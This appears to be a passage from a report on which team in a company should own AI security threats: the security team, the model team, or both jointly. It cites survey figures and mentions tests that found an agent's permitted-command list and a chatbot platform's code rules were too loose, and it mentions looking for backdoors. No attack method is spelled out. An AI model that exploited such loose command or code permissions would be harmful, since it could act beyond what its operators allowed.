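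A company could instead give all the threats to one team. Microsoft made a case for the security team when it introduced the 2020 matrix: "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem." Security staff know how attackers behave, can compare incidents across many products, and don't have to meet the model team's delivery targets. The IBM tests described by Eykholt and colleagues show what can happen without security staff. The developers of the GitHub assistant based its flawed list of permitted commands on those the agent had often used in benchmark tests. They chose commands that made the agent useful, and a security specialist might well have recognized the danger.

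The main argument against central ownership is that the security team doesn't control the data, models or payment systems. Erwin reports on a survey by his employer, Fastly, in which 73 per cent of organizations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach. But IT operations helped manage incidents at 69 per cent of organizations, and cybersecurity teams did so at 64 per cent, so the CISO often has to rely on people who work for someone else.

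If the model team owns the decision, it can act on it directly by dropping a dataset, retraining the model or going back to last month's version, without asking anyone's permission. It is also likely to hear first about a new use for the model. But its managers judge it by accuracy and speed, and it may underestimate what an outsider can do. The makers of the second product that IBM tested, a platform for designing chatbots, put few restrictions on what code could run because they assumed that customers would add their own safeguards before using a chatbot in production. A model team also doesn't control the order system, where one of the most effective checks belongs.

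Joint ownership suits these attacks because addressing most of the support agent's threats takes knowledge from more than one team. In Fastly's survey, 62 per cent said that shared responsibility improves response times, though this is their opinion and not a measurement. The danger is that ownership becomes unclear. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that ownership was clear and another 43 per cent said that it wasn't. Zeltser warns companies that distribute ownership not to let "everyone's responsibility" become nobody's. If two teams are jointly responsible for finding backdoors, for example, each may wait for the other to look.

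The allocation in the table is a form of joint ownership that is meant to avoid this by sharing the work but naming one accountable person for each threat. The drawback is that three owners have to understand attacks outside their field, and somebody has to keep the list current. A small company might reasonably assign every row to one engineer who runs the whole system.

No direct comparison of these three arrangements supports a firm choice between them. Fastly found that half of "AI-first" organizations lacked clear accountability, compared with 23 per cent of the others. AI-first organizations also took longer to recover from incidents (6.8 months against 3.9), and 44 per cent said attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, against 6 per cent of the others. Unclear ownership may have contributed to these differences, but organizations that use more AI also have more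 of it to attack and more systems to restore. To separate these explanations, Fastly would have to compare AI-first organizations with and without clear owners.
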